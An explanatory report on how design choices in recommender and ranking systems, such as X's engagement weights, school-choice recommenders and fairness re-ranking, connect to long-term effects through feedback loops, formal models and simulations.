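# How design choices in recommender and ranking systems are linked to long-term effects on companies, users and society

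## How these systems work and why their long-term effects are hard to trace

Search engines, social media feeds, online shops and school-choice websites hold far more material than one person can look through, so they use software to select a small part of it and rank it. How engineers build this software partly determines what people read, buy and apply for, and who gets an audience.

In *Visibility Allocation Systems* (2025), Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues proposed the term "visibility allocation system" for any automated or partly automated system that decides which items, people or information a given user sees. Examples include the feed on X (formerly Twitter), a page of search results, and a program that does the initial screening of job applications. Unlike older terms such as "information access system", the term also covers the auctions that determine which advertisements appear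 on a page.

A recommender or ranking system starts with a collection of alternatives, such as videos, job candidates or schools. It also takes in information from the people it affects. They provide some of it deliberately, through ratings, search terms and filter settings, and some without thinking about it, through clicks and watch time. The system then has to present a selection that meets those people's needs. Ionescu and colleagues include screen layout in the problem because it can change the accuracy and fairness of the result. They also allow for output that was not in the collection, since a language model can write a summary instead of choosing a document.

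### The tools inside the system

A visibility allocation system consists of several tools, and engineers make separate design choices for each one. A design choice is a decision about how one tool works, such as which sorting order a shop uses by default.

| Tool | Input | Design choice | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Items, and the conditions a user picks, such as a price limit | Which conditions to offer and how to check them | Every item that meets the conditions |
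| Sort | Items, and a criterion such as date or price | Which criteria to offer and which sorting method to use | The same items in a new order |
| Search | Items and a query | How to compare the query with each item | The best matches, usually in order of estimated relevance |
| Recommender | Items, data about users, and a need that the user states or the tool infers | The algorithm, which settles how much each kind of evidence counts | A personal ranked list |
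| Moderation | Posts or accounts | What counts as a violation, and how sure the tool must be before it acts | Posts or accounts to remove or restrict |
| Forecasting | Past outcomes, such as earlier pupils' exam results at each school | Which outcome to predict, and with what model | A predicted outcome for each new case |

Filters and sorts are the simplest of these systems, and most of the others combine them with some way of scoring items. A search engine first filters documents, for instance by keeping only those that contain at least one word of the query, and then sorts the remaining ones by estimated relevance. A tool that sorts items by a computed score is called a ranker. Recommenders need no query, which makes them useful for news because, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out, people cannot search for events they have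 not heard of.

### Who has a stake in the result

A stakeholder is any party that the system affects. Users want relevant results and want to remain satisfied over time. Producers, such as creators, sellers, publishers, musicians and schools, supply the items and depend on visibility for their audience and often for their income. The company that runs the system cares about future revenue. Society, including people who never use the service, has an interest in matters such as polarization and inequality, and legislators act partly on its behalf.

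These interests can conflict, sometimes within one person. Stray and colleagues note that entertaining material may satisfy a user now, while more informative material might serve the same user better later. An informed public may also be good for society, regardless of what the user wants to watch. There are rules for weighing one party's interests against another's, but all of them require an estimate of how a given design affects each party.

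The long-term effects of these systems are hard to estimate. Ionescu and colleagues describe the main difficulty as "connecting tool-level design choices with long-term effects". For practical reasons, engineers mostly evaluate one tool at a time. They judge a comment filter by its accuracy and by whether creators like it, a sorting algorithm by its speed, and a search tool by relevance and clicks. They judge a recommender by its precision (how many of its suggestions the user wanted) and recall (how many of the wanted items it found). But stakeholders care about the combined effects of all the tools over months and years, and a tool that scores well on its own measures can still do damage on that scale. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of online dating, where users may be pleased with a racially biased filter. In the long run, such a filter could lead more people to pair off within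 their own racial group, which could in turn worsen income inequality.

### How a ranking score works

One number in a social media ranker is enough to see where the difficulty comes from. Most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. For each user and each post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability of every action on a list. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

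score = (like weight × probability of a like) + (reply weight × probability of a reply) + …

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The model estimates the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights.

Suppose two posts compete for the top place in one person's feed, and the ranking counts only likes and replies. Post A is pleasant and gets few replies, while post B is something people tend to argue with. A like has a weight of 0.5 throughout, and the probabilities are invented.

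| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 13.5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.050 + 0.027 = 0.077 | 0.050 + 0.002 = 0.052 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.020 + 0.135 = 0.155 | 0.020 + 0.010 = 0.030 |

With the higher reply weight, B scores twice as high as A, while with the lower one A scores well above B. The order flips at a reply weight of 3.75, where A's advantage on likes (0.06 × 0.5 = 0.030) equals B's advantage on replies (0.008 × 3.75 = 0.030).

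The weights of 0.5 and 13.5 are Twitter's own. The company released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the first version of the formula in a file that came with the code. By his reading, given in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like as much as half a retweet. Twitter then replaced the file. The newer list, which appears in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, has 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

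X has since rebuilt the system around a model adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions. X added the weights it currently uses to the public code on 13 August 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of that release, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. The weight for a reply rises to 20 if the post is original and its author and the reader follow each other. With weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, post B still scores higher, by 0.070 to 0.060.

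By December the like weight was 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release. In the example, this raises the reply weight at which the two posts tie from 3.75 to 5.31. Mick gives no figure for the weight of an ordinary reply. If it is still 5, post A now wins by 0.081 to 0.078, and the company has reversed the order without changing the reply weight.

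JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular reader will act, and that the formula contains no count of likes or reports that a post has already received. The claim that circulated after the August release, that one report of abuse (weight −234) cancels 468 likes, is therefore wrong. Rare actions also need large weights to have any influence on the sum. The drop from 13.5 to 5 does not by itself show that X values replies less than it did in 2023, because the model that supplies the probabilities has also changed.

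### Following one change through the system

Suppose a company cuts its reply weight from 13.5 to 1 and wants to know what effects this will have over the next two years.

Cutting the reply weight should first change what people see by moving post A above post B, but even that depends on the system's other tools. According to JOPR's account of the August code, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. After the ranker adds up the scores, further rules multiply the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375. They also multiply the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow by 0.75 and spread out similar posts. A separate filter removes some posts, with stricter rules for accounts the reader does not follow, and the software that places advertisements can then reorder the rest. If post A comes from an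 account the reader does not follow and is that author's second post among the candidates, its score falls from 0.052 to 0.024. Post B, from a friend the reader follows, keeps its score of 0.030 and stays above post A, so the cut in the reply weight does not change the order of the two posts for this reader.

These multipliers remained after xAI said earlier in 2026 that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", a line quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. Narayanan had the same problem with the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. He warned that this did not necessarily mean two to four times the reach. The gain could be smaller or larger depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know, if it had run the experiment.

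Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users the new version and compare them with the rest. This works well when each person's behaviour depends only on the version they have, but on a social network it often also depends on which version other people have. Statisticians call this interference. For example, if the new version shows people fewer posts they want to argue with, they write fewer replies. Some of those replies would have gone to people in the comparison group, who now have fewer conversations to return to and may post less themselves. Activity then falls in both groups, so the difference between them understates what would happen if everyone had the new version. Interference can also make a test overstate an effect. If sellers with the new version win customers from sellers in the comparison group, the test shows a gain that would vanish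 once every seller had the new version.

The model also keeps learning from what users do. After the cut, fewer people see posts like B, so the company collects fewer replies to them and has less evidence about who would have replied. The next version of the model bases its predictions on this smaller record, and those predictions affect what people see next. This cycle, in which the system's output changes behaviour and the behaviour changes later output, is called a feedback loop. Because of it, the size of an effect in the first week is a poor guide to its size after six months. Putting the old weight back may not restore the old feed, at least until the model has new data. Narayanan considers data much more important than code here, and says that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

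Producers respond too, though usually more slowly. When replies greatly increase a post's reach, creators can gain audience by ending posts with a question or picking a fight. If the ranker later gives replies less weight, creators who rely on such posts lose audience, and some will try something else. X has evidently had trouble with these posts. Mick describes labels that X's spam check now attaches to posts that push people to reply. The stated effect is that the ranker ignores the predicted replies to those posts. He could not confirm that the rule is in force, because the public code does not include the final switch.

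A ranking system may have changed again by the time creators have adjusted to it. In Mick's list, the weight for "not interested", the button readers press to see less of something, goes from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, by December, −55.72. In July, X had also begun to favour replies from people the reader follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). If creators are making different posts by the winter, it is hard to say which of these changes they are reacting to.

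Research on these formulas also goes out of date. In 2023, Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore how long people pause on a post, since counting pauses rewards posts that people stare at but don't like. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for every second a user is predicted to pause on it. A month after X published that formula, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulated a feed with the 2023 weights for replies, retweets and likes, plus a weight of 2.0 for quote posts, which the 2023 list did not include. Its results may hold for a feed of that design, but X no longer uses that design.

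A company mainly wants to know whether a change to its recommender makes money, but this takes time to find out. Time spent in the app and advertising income may move within days. A reader who finds the new feed dull may take a year to cancel a subscription, and one who finds it calmer and more pleasant may take as long to start opening the app more often. Stray and colleagues observe that subscription services need to keep their users, but that current recommender designs struggle with such distant outcomes. In many businesses, better recommendations also do not translate directly into revenue, and where the income comes from advertising, a separate recommender with different objectives often selects the ads. Companies therefore tend to base decisions on proxy metrics, which are short-term measures that stand in for results they cannot yet observe.

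The company can at least ask users how satisfied they are. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, and X could compare the answers with what each person had seen. Outsiders cannot, because they have no access to the survey answers, to the experiments or to the trained models, which Narayanan says platforms generally cannot release without violating users' privacy. Code alone is a poor substitute, partly because platforms change the weights so often that they store the real values separately. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists 30 weights in the older Twitter code, all with a default value of zero, and 22 of them can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. When X published part of its new code in January 2026, Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, questioned in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* whether it would bring clarity, since the role of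 the Grok model in setting priorities remained unclear. X released a fuller version in August. On the same day, Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their…*, reported that X was testing a way for users to check whether it had limited their posts. That may help producers, but it would not show whether readers are happier.

Even with full access, researchers would disagree about what to measure. Satisfaction is hard to measure well. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, settings that do nothing, can make users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects of controls that did work. Outcomes for society are even harder to measure. When Stray and colleagues drew up a list of values for recommender systems, with ratings from about 40 people in companies, universities and civil society, they found that the main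 challenge was defining a set of overlapping and often vague concepts. Polarization, for example, can mean that people's opinions on policy have moved apart, or it can mean affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. One may rise while the other stays the same. People also use several platforms and carry material between them, which makes it hard to attribute a change in public opinion to any single feed. If replies fall by a fifth after the company cuts the weight, there may be fewer quarrels or less debate, and a researcher who only counts replies can't tell which.

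## Diagrams and formal models of the whole system

A change in the weight a ranking system gives to replies passes through filters, advertising software, readers and creators before it affects anyone's satisfaction or income. To trace its effects, an analyst needs to know which parts of the system feed into which others. Ionescu and colleagues propose mapping these connections with data-flow diagrams, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to plan business systems.

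### Data-flow diagrams

In a data-flow diagram, a circle stands for a process, which takes in data and produces new data. A rectangle stands for a stakeholder, and a rectangle without its vertical sides stands for a data store, which keeps data for later use. Full arrows show data moving between these elements, such as a user's query going to the search tool on a social media platform. Each record in the data store has a key, such as a user's ID number, so an analyst can follow the same person through several processes.

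Ionescu and colleagues adapt the method in two ways. First, the main circles represent the tools that affect what people see, such as moderation, search and the recommender, whereas older diagrams mostly cover office procedures such as recording a payment or issuing an invoice. Second, they add a dotted arrow to show that a stakeholder takes part in a process. Older diagrams treat people outside the company only as sources or destinations of data. But a YouTube creator may interview people or discuss the news, so both the creator and society get a dotted arrow to the circle for making videos. The diagram therefore includes activities outside the company's software, which are part of many feedback loops.

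Ionescu and colleagues also recommend keeping a table of what researchers have found about each process and a dated log of design changes. Readers could use the log to see which version of a system a study describes.

Tom DeMarco, who helped to popularise data-flow diagrams, later noted that diagrams of large systems could fill a whole wall and become hard to maintain. Ionescu and colleagues suggest interactive versions in which clicking a circle opens a more detailed diagram. They prefer data-flow diagrams to more technical notations because people from different fields can read them, and because companies need not reveal how each tool works. But the arrows show only that one part affects another, not how strongly.

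### The loop in school choice

Their worked example is the assignment of pupils to high schools. In many large cities, students rank the schools, and a fixed procedure called a matching mechanism uses the rankings to give each student a place. A 2001 US law allowed students at low-performing schools to transfer, but at first few did, partly because parents could not easily tell which school would help their child. *SmartChoice* (Wilson, Leland and colleagues, 2009) described an online recommender for low-income families in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a school district in North Carolina. Focus group members used the first version when choosing schools in early 2008.

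A system that combines such a recommender with a matching mechanism has five processes:

| Process | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Collecting information | Students' details | Student records |
| 1b. Prediction | Past students' results and new students' records | A predicted result for each new student at each school |
| 1c. Presentation | The predictions | The schools as the student sees them |
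| 2. Matching | Students' rankings of schools | A school for each student |
| 3. Teaching | Students and their assigned schools | Exam results, which go into the data store |

The exam results in the last row are also the input for the next round of predictions. They affect how later students rank the schools, which affects which schools those students attend and what results the schools record next. The diagram shows this loop as a closed path of arrows. Students and schools both have dotted arrows to the teaching process, so a school can influence the data that will later steer students towards or away from it.

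Researchers had studied the parts separately, measuring the accuracy and bias of predictions, surveying parents about SmartChoice (most were very satisfied) and comparing matching mechanisms. Ionescu and colleagues write that the loop is "glaringly obvious" on the diagram, yet nobody described it until about 15 years after Wilson and colleagues proposed the system. They are counting to a 2023 conference paper. *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation* (Ionescu, Du and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of that paper, described the loop 12 years after the SmartChoice article.

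Stefania Ionescu is first author on all three papers, and a loop is easier to see on a diagram when you already know it's there. A stronger test would be to give diagrams of other systems to people who don't know of any loops in them and see what they find.

In 1987 Boston decided to let families choose schools, and in 1999 it adopted what economists now call the Boston mechanism. It switched to deferred acceptance in 2005 because the old procedure rewarded families who misstated their preferences, and in 2013 it introduced a policy based on where students live. The 2008 entry in the log for this case is SmartChoice, which ran in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, so the log is not evidence that Boston ever had the complete loop.

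### Why a school might withhold support

In *Strategic Behavior in Two-sided Matching Markets with Recommendation-enhanced Preference-formation* (2023), Ionescu, Du and colleagues asked whether a school could exploit the fact that it takes part in matching every year, while each student takes part only once. If the school gives weaker students less support, their results get worse. The prediction model then predicts poor results there for similar students, who rank the school lower, so the school gets fewer of them. The researchers call this an "adversarial interaction attack", in which the school accepts a loss now to change later predictions.

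The proof uses a market with two schools, A and B, that have one place each. Each year, a stronger and a weaker student arrive. Each school decides what result its student gets, from 0 to 1, and a result of 1 is worth 1 to the school. The stronger student needs no costly support. For the weaker student, support costs three-quarters of what the result is worth, so full support leaves the school with 0.25. In any single year, full support is still the school's best choice, because giving none would leave it with 0.

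The prediction for each student at each school is the result that the last student of the same type got there. A lottery decides which student chooses first. If both schools have the same record, each gets the weaker student half the time and gains an average of (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 a year.

Now suppose that A starts giving weaker students worse results than B does, and that students trust the predictions completely. If the weaker student chooses first, that student goes to B. If the stronger student chooses first, they are equally likely to choose A or B, and the weaker student gets the remaining place. A therefore gets the weaker student in only one year out of four on average. A gives up 0.25 in the year it starts, but from then on it gains 0.75 a year on average, even if it gives the weaker student no support.

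Whether this pays depends on how much the school cares about the future. If β is the value today of one unit next year, and l is the share of the result that the school withholds, withholding pays when

β > 4l / (3 × (1 + l)).

A school that withholds everything (l = 1) benefits if β is above 2/3. A school that withholds a tenth needs a β of just over 0.12. The threshold is so low for small amounts because, in this model, even a tiny difference between the two schools' records changes the recommendation.

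School B then has a reason to respond. If β is above 4/5, its best reply is to withhold slightly more support than A, which steers weaker students back to A. A can do the same in turn, and the process continues until neither school gives weaker students any support. Neither school can then gain by changing its policy alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Each school now gains only 0.5 a year, down from 0.625 at the start, and the weaker student's result has fallen from 1 to 0.

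The benefit of withholding support grows as predictions become more accurate and students trust them more, both of which designers usually aim for. Suppose each student follows the recommendation half the time, and the recommendation matches the schools' records 80% of the time. A school that withholds all support then gains 0.575 a year, which is less than it would gain by giving full support. Withholding a tenth of the support gains it 0.67 a year, which is more than full support would. If students ignore the predictions, or the predictions are no better than chance, full support is the best policy. Full support is also best if every student needs costly support and the other school supports its students fully, because a bad record can't then bring in students who cost less to support.

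One of the theorems' assumptions is that each school treats weaker students the same way every year, whatever the other school does. This matters a great deal for the race to the bottom because it excludes a school that gives full support as long as its rival does and retaliates if the rival stops. In repeated games, such threats can keep both sides cooperating. Ionescu, Du and colleagues defend the exclusion in the paper's supplement, arguing that schools would be unlikely to discuss such discrimination openly and that one school could not easily prove what another was doing.

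### Simulating a larger market

The supplement also contains an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which simulated students and schools follow set rules. It has two or ten schools, with 20 students per school each year, and runs for 100 years. Students arrive with a level of knowledge between 0 and 5, and every school can bring every student up to 5. Students rank schools by combining the predictions with each school's average results from the previous year.

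How much a school gains by withholding support depends on the matching mechanism. Under deferred acceptance, schools admit students provisionally and can replace a student with a higher-priority one. With one place per student, a school that withheld support increased its total benefit by a little over 50%. Under the Boston mechanism, schools fill places permanently in each round, starting with students who ranked them first. With four students for every place, withholding support more than doubled the school's benefit. Withholding support did not increase the school's benefit when students chose in order of their knowledge on arrival, from strongest to weakest.

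When two schools kept responding to each other, they went from withholding 25% to 50% and eventually to 100%, as in the proof. The average student result fell by about 43%. Students who arrived with a knowledge level of 0 bore the entire loss, because the schools considered them expensive.

One default setting means the school loses unusually little by withholding help. The school gains 1 for each point it adds to a student's result, minus 0.95 for providing the help, so it loses only 0.05 for each point it withholds. In the standard version of the strategy, it withholds 0.2 points from each weaker student, which loses it 0.01, and it comes out ahead from the third year. If the 0.95 is changed to 0.5, withholding loses the school ten times as much, and the benefits take longer to arrive.

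Neither the proof nor the simulation uses data from real schools. Ionescu and colleagues write that little is known about whether schools behave this way, and suggest surveys and experimental games. There is much more evidence about families. The review *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reports that, in laboratory experiments and in real cities, families have consistently misstated their preferences when the mechanism rewarded it, which often harmed less informed families. This evidence helped persuade Boston and Amsterdam to adopt deferred acceptance.

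A real school would find the strategy harder to use than a simulated one. It cannot set exam results exactly, and it would need to know how the prediction tool uses them. It would also have to avoid getting caught, and the supplement does not settle how easily outsiders could detect the practice. But a school may produce the same outcome without planning to. If it cuts support for weaker students to save money, the predictions will still steer such students away.

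A district could remove the incentive by training the model only on results from before it announced the tool, because nothing a school did afterwards would change the predictions. But the predictions would become less accurate as schools changed.

### Why short measurements can mislead

In the simulation, the measured effect of withholding support can depend on how long a researcher watches. When help costs 0.5 per point, a school that withholds all support is significantly worse off for up to 16 years and significantly better off only from year 45. A researcher would conclude after ten years that withholding all support harms the school, but after 50 years that it benefits the school. Few head teachers would wait 45 years, so at this cost the incentive to withhold all support is also weaker in practice than the final total suggests.

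Feedback loops can also hide the size of an effect whose direction never changes. Suppose a ranking change gives a creator 100 extra views. The recommender takes these as a sign of popularity, which brings another 90 views in the next round, then 81, and so on. If a fraction g of the advantage carries over each time, an initial advantage of 1 unit grows to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

This holds for any g between 0 and 1. With g = 0.9, the creator's 100 views eventually become 1,000.

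| Fraction carried over (g) | Total after 1 round | Total after 7 rounds | Eventual total | Rounds to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.2 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 6.0 | 20 | 45 |

After one round, the three cases look identical. After seven, a researcher would have seen almost the whole effect at g = 0.5, about half of it at 0.9 and less than a third at 0.95. The effect at 0.95 will eventually be twice the effect at 0.9, but after seven rounds they differ by only 0.8 units, which ordinary variation in the data could easily hide.

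A round is one pass through the loop. Seven rounds take a week for a feed that updates its model every day, but seven years for school choice. By then, the district may well have changed the matching mechanism.

If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the advantage keeps growing until something else stops it, such as a lack of new viewers. A loop can also reduce an initial gain. If users tire of a creator they see too often, each gain may cause a smaller loss in the next round. With g = −0.5, an initial gain of 1 settles at about 0.67, so the first measurement overstates the long-term gain. The formula assumes that g stays constant, which is unlikely over long periods, but it shows that a company cannot simply multiply a first-week result by a standard factor.

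### Recommenders as control systems

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system that changes over time, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Engineers have long used it to manage feedback loops in machines, and *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies it to users, creators and the recommender itself. Each of the three has a state, such as a user's interests, and an output, such as clicks. Equations describe how recommendations change the state of users and creators, and how the output of users and creators then changes the recommender.

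Their first example has 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, 495 and 505. In each round, members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and members of the larger group, who are slightly more interested in the content, have a 50% chance. Users who get no recommendation leave, and a new user replaces each one. Because people tend to join platforms where they find others like themselves, a newcomer's chance of belonging to each group equals that group's current share of users. The smaller group's expected share falls from 49.5% to 47% after one round, about 33% after seven and 11% after twenty. Most of this decline comes from the difference in the chance of getting a recommendation, and the initial difference in group size has little effect.

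A recommender that maximises immediate engagement makes such a loop worse. At each step it favours the more active group, which becomes more active still, while the other group gets less attention and drifts away. De Pasquale and colleagues contrast this with a recommender that maximises a sum over many rounds:

U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …

Here U scores each round on both engagement and fairness, and γ sets how much later rounds matter. The recommender must also account for how its current choices will change the number of active users later. It may then give the less active group more attention than immediate engagement would justify, because this keeps the group on the platform.

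De Pasquale and colleagues argue this from the equations and earlier research, and do not simulate the second recommender. Because its score includes fairness, this recommender unsurprisingly serves the smaller group well. A recommender that optimized only long-term engagement would do the same if the group's later activity made up for the engagement lost at first, which depends on how strongly people respond to better recommendations.

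A feed has to rank posts within seconds, whereas users drift away over months. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore divide the work between two controllers. The slow one sets a target, such as how many views new creators should receive in a week. The fast one adds a bonus to the ranking score of any group that has fallen behind:

new score = old score + sensitivity × shortfall

If the target is 700 views in seven days, the group should have 300 after three. If it has only 240, it is 60 short, and with a sensitivity of 0.001, each of its posts gains 0.06 points. The bonus disappears once the group catches up. Because the target covers the whole week, the feed can show more sport at the weekend, when more sports fans are online, and less on Monday. This links the tool's design directly to a long-term goal, although someone still has to choose the right target.

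Another example shows how hard that choice is. A platform has two groups of 100 users each who prefer a popular creator, and a group of 10 who prefer a niche creator. All users value their favourite at 0.9. If the platform gives each user one recommendation, their favourite, the niche creator reaches less than 5% of users. Creators in this model tend to leave when they reach fewer than 10%, so the niche creator probably leaves, and the small group is left with the popular creator, whom they value at only 0.2.

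A guaranteed minimum audience for every creator would prevent this, but it would also force the platform to promote a third creator whom hardly anyone likes. De Pasquale and colleagues get better results with a minimum that depends on how much users value each creator's work.

They argue that fairness measures can improve a platform's performance over time, but in this example total satisfaction barely changes. To give the niche creator 12% of recommendations, which in the model means an 88% chance of staying another round, the platform has to recommend their work to about 15 users in one of the large groups. Those users value it at 0.4, so together they lose about 7.6 units a round. If the niche creator left, the small group would lose 7. The measure mainly protects 10 people at the expense of others. That may be a good reason to adopt it, but a company interested only in total satisfaction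 would gain nothing.

The results also depend on what the equations assume about people. In another example, a user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and every recommendation pulls it towards the item's own position. The recommender shows items at 1 to users above 0.5 and items at 0 to everyone else. If each item closes a tenth of the distance, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten rounds. Showing random items keeps opinions away from the extremes, with some loss of engagement. The model assumes that people move towards what they see and engage most with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them.

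Models like these can show that an effect is possible and how it would occur. The school-choice proof does this well because it also identifies conditions under which the effect disappears, which a district could check. The models can't be used to estimate how many students in a district would lose support, or how many users a company would lose, because their key numbers are illustrative. De Pasquale and colleagues call their simulations intentionally simple and say that validated models of how users and creators change are scarce.

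In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that formal models can also help people monitor running systems and plan interventions. For this, the quantities in the model must be measurable. A company could estimate g by giving some randomly chosen creators extra views once, then recording how many more views they receive than a comparison group in each later round. The company would have to run the experiment long enough to distinguish a g of 0.9 from one of 0.95, and keep the comparison group from losing the views that the other creators gain.

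## Simulations of long-term effects

The school-choice simulation used invented students. Simulations of shops, film sites and music services usually start from records of what real people bought, watched or played, and generate new behaviour from there. Most follow the same steps:

1. The researchers take a catalogue of items and a set of users, and train a recommender on the users' past choices.
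2. The recommender gives each user a personal list.
3. Each user picks something, following a choice rule that the researchers have written.
4. The program adds the new choices to the data and retrains the recommender.
5. The program records outcomes, such as the range of things each user has bought and the sales of each producer.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for dozens of rounds. The researchers can then swap in another recommender and rerun the same two years with the same people, which no experiment can do. A simulation also avoids the interference that can distort an A/B test, because everyone can get the first design in one run and the second in another.

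A simulation can calculate gains separately for each stakeholder. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) describes SMORES, a simulator that does this for consumers, providers and recommenders and lets consumers switch to a rival recommender. Of the five simulators listed in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026), only SMORES directly supports competition between recommenders.

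Step 3 is the weak point. If the rule doesn't match how people choose, good data in step 1 will not make the result reliable.

### The diversity paradox

Some researchers have found that recommenders lead each person to buy a wider range of products while overall sales concentrate on fewer products, a pattern called the diversity paradox. Suppose ten people each buy a different product, and a recommender leads them all to buy coffee as well. Each person now buys two products instead of one, but coffee makes up half of all sales. Other researchers have found that recommendations narrow what each person consumes.

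Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated both effects with two datasets. The first covers Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020 by US customers who volunteered their order histories. After the researchers removed irregular shoppers, 1,021 users and 1,448 items remained. The items appear to be product categories, such as coffee. The second dataset covers the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm from 2006 to 2008 and includes 9,254 artists.

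The researchers tested eight recommenders. Each started with six months of real data and then ran for two simulated years in daily steps, retraining at the end of every month. For each purchase, the simulated user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. The researchers set this rate at 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%. Otherwise the user chooses without the recommender from a mixture of generally popular items (40%), items from their own history (40%) and items they have never bought (20%). Within this mixture, the choice depends on an item's popularity, a bonus for rare items, and chance. The formula doesn't include how much a given user likes a given item, so personal taste affects the choice mainly through past purchases.

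The simulation takes the number of purchases per day from the real records, so simulated customers can't buy more when recommendations are good or leave when they are bad. The results therefore can't show how recommendations affect revenue or how many customers stay.

Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few items. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had clearly more varied listening. On Amazon, the difference in the variety of users' purchases was slight, but total sales became much more concentrated. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient for total sales was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the top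 seller, by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. On Last.fm, the concentration of total listening changed little, and the most popular music gained plays mostly from people who already listened to it.

Measuring every month gives a different answer. At every adoption rate, individual diversity fell steadily over the two years. Some invented numbers show how both findings can be true:

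| Adoption rate | Individual Gini, first month | Individual Gini, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A researcher who looks only at the last column would report that recommendations make consumption more varied, but following the bottom row would lead them to report that consumption becomes less varied while people use the recommender.

Recommendations widened people's choices in this simulation. The last column isolates their effect by comparing the same people after the same two years at different adoption rates, so Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the gain "illusory". The monthly decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, so recommendations can't be its only cause. The choice rule probably contributes, since it keeps offering people what they already buy. Some of the decline may also come from the measure. Someone who buys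 coffee and one new thing every week has a Gini coefficient of 0 after the first week. After ten weeks it is 0.41, because they have bought coffee ten times and everything else once, although their habits haven't changed. This effect is strongest in short histories, and these users started with six months of purchases, so it is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

On Amazon, a quick test of what share of the items each recommender recommended before the simulation began would have identified the ones that concentrated sales most sharply. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR recommended only 2%, 4% and 7% of the items, while the other five each recommended at least 39%. On Last.fm, the same test would have misled a company. SpectralCF initially recommended 57% of the artists, more than any other recommender, but listening ended up most evenly spread under ItemKNN, which initially recommended 26%.

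### Whether fairness lasts

A design can also start out fair and become unfair later. D'Amour and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in 2020 with simulated bank loans. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), they showed that analysing a single step fails to predict long-term behaviour, even with only two groups and a fixed pool of applicants.

In recommenders, the feedback loop that favours popular items makes it hard for new musicians and small sellers to find an audience. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) asked whether two known corrections keep working in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*. Both re-rank a finished list of recommendations. xQuAD moves up items outside the group of bestsellers that accounts for 80% of transactions, and Calibration matches the mix of popular and obscure items to each user's history.

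Researchers ran eight recommenders and a plain bestseller list for 50 rounds on four datasets covering films, music and products. In each round, every user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it at about 4 out of 5. Because the picks were random, any drift towards popular items must have come from the recommender. On Epinions, a product review site, 8,485 users each added one choice per round, spread over 8,462 items. The researchers calculated that random recommendations would therefore raise the average popularity of recommended items by about 1 per round, but it rose much faster under the real recommenders.

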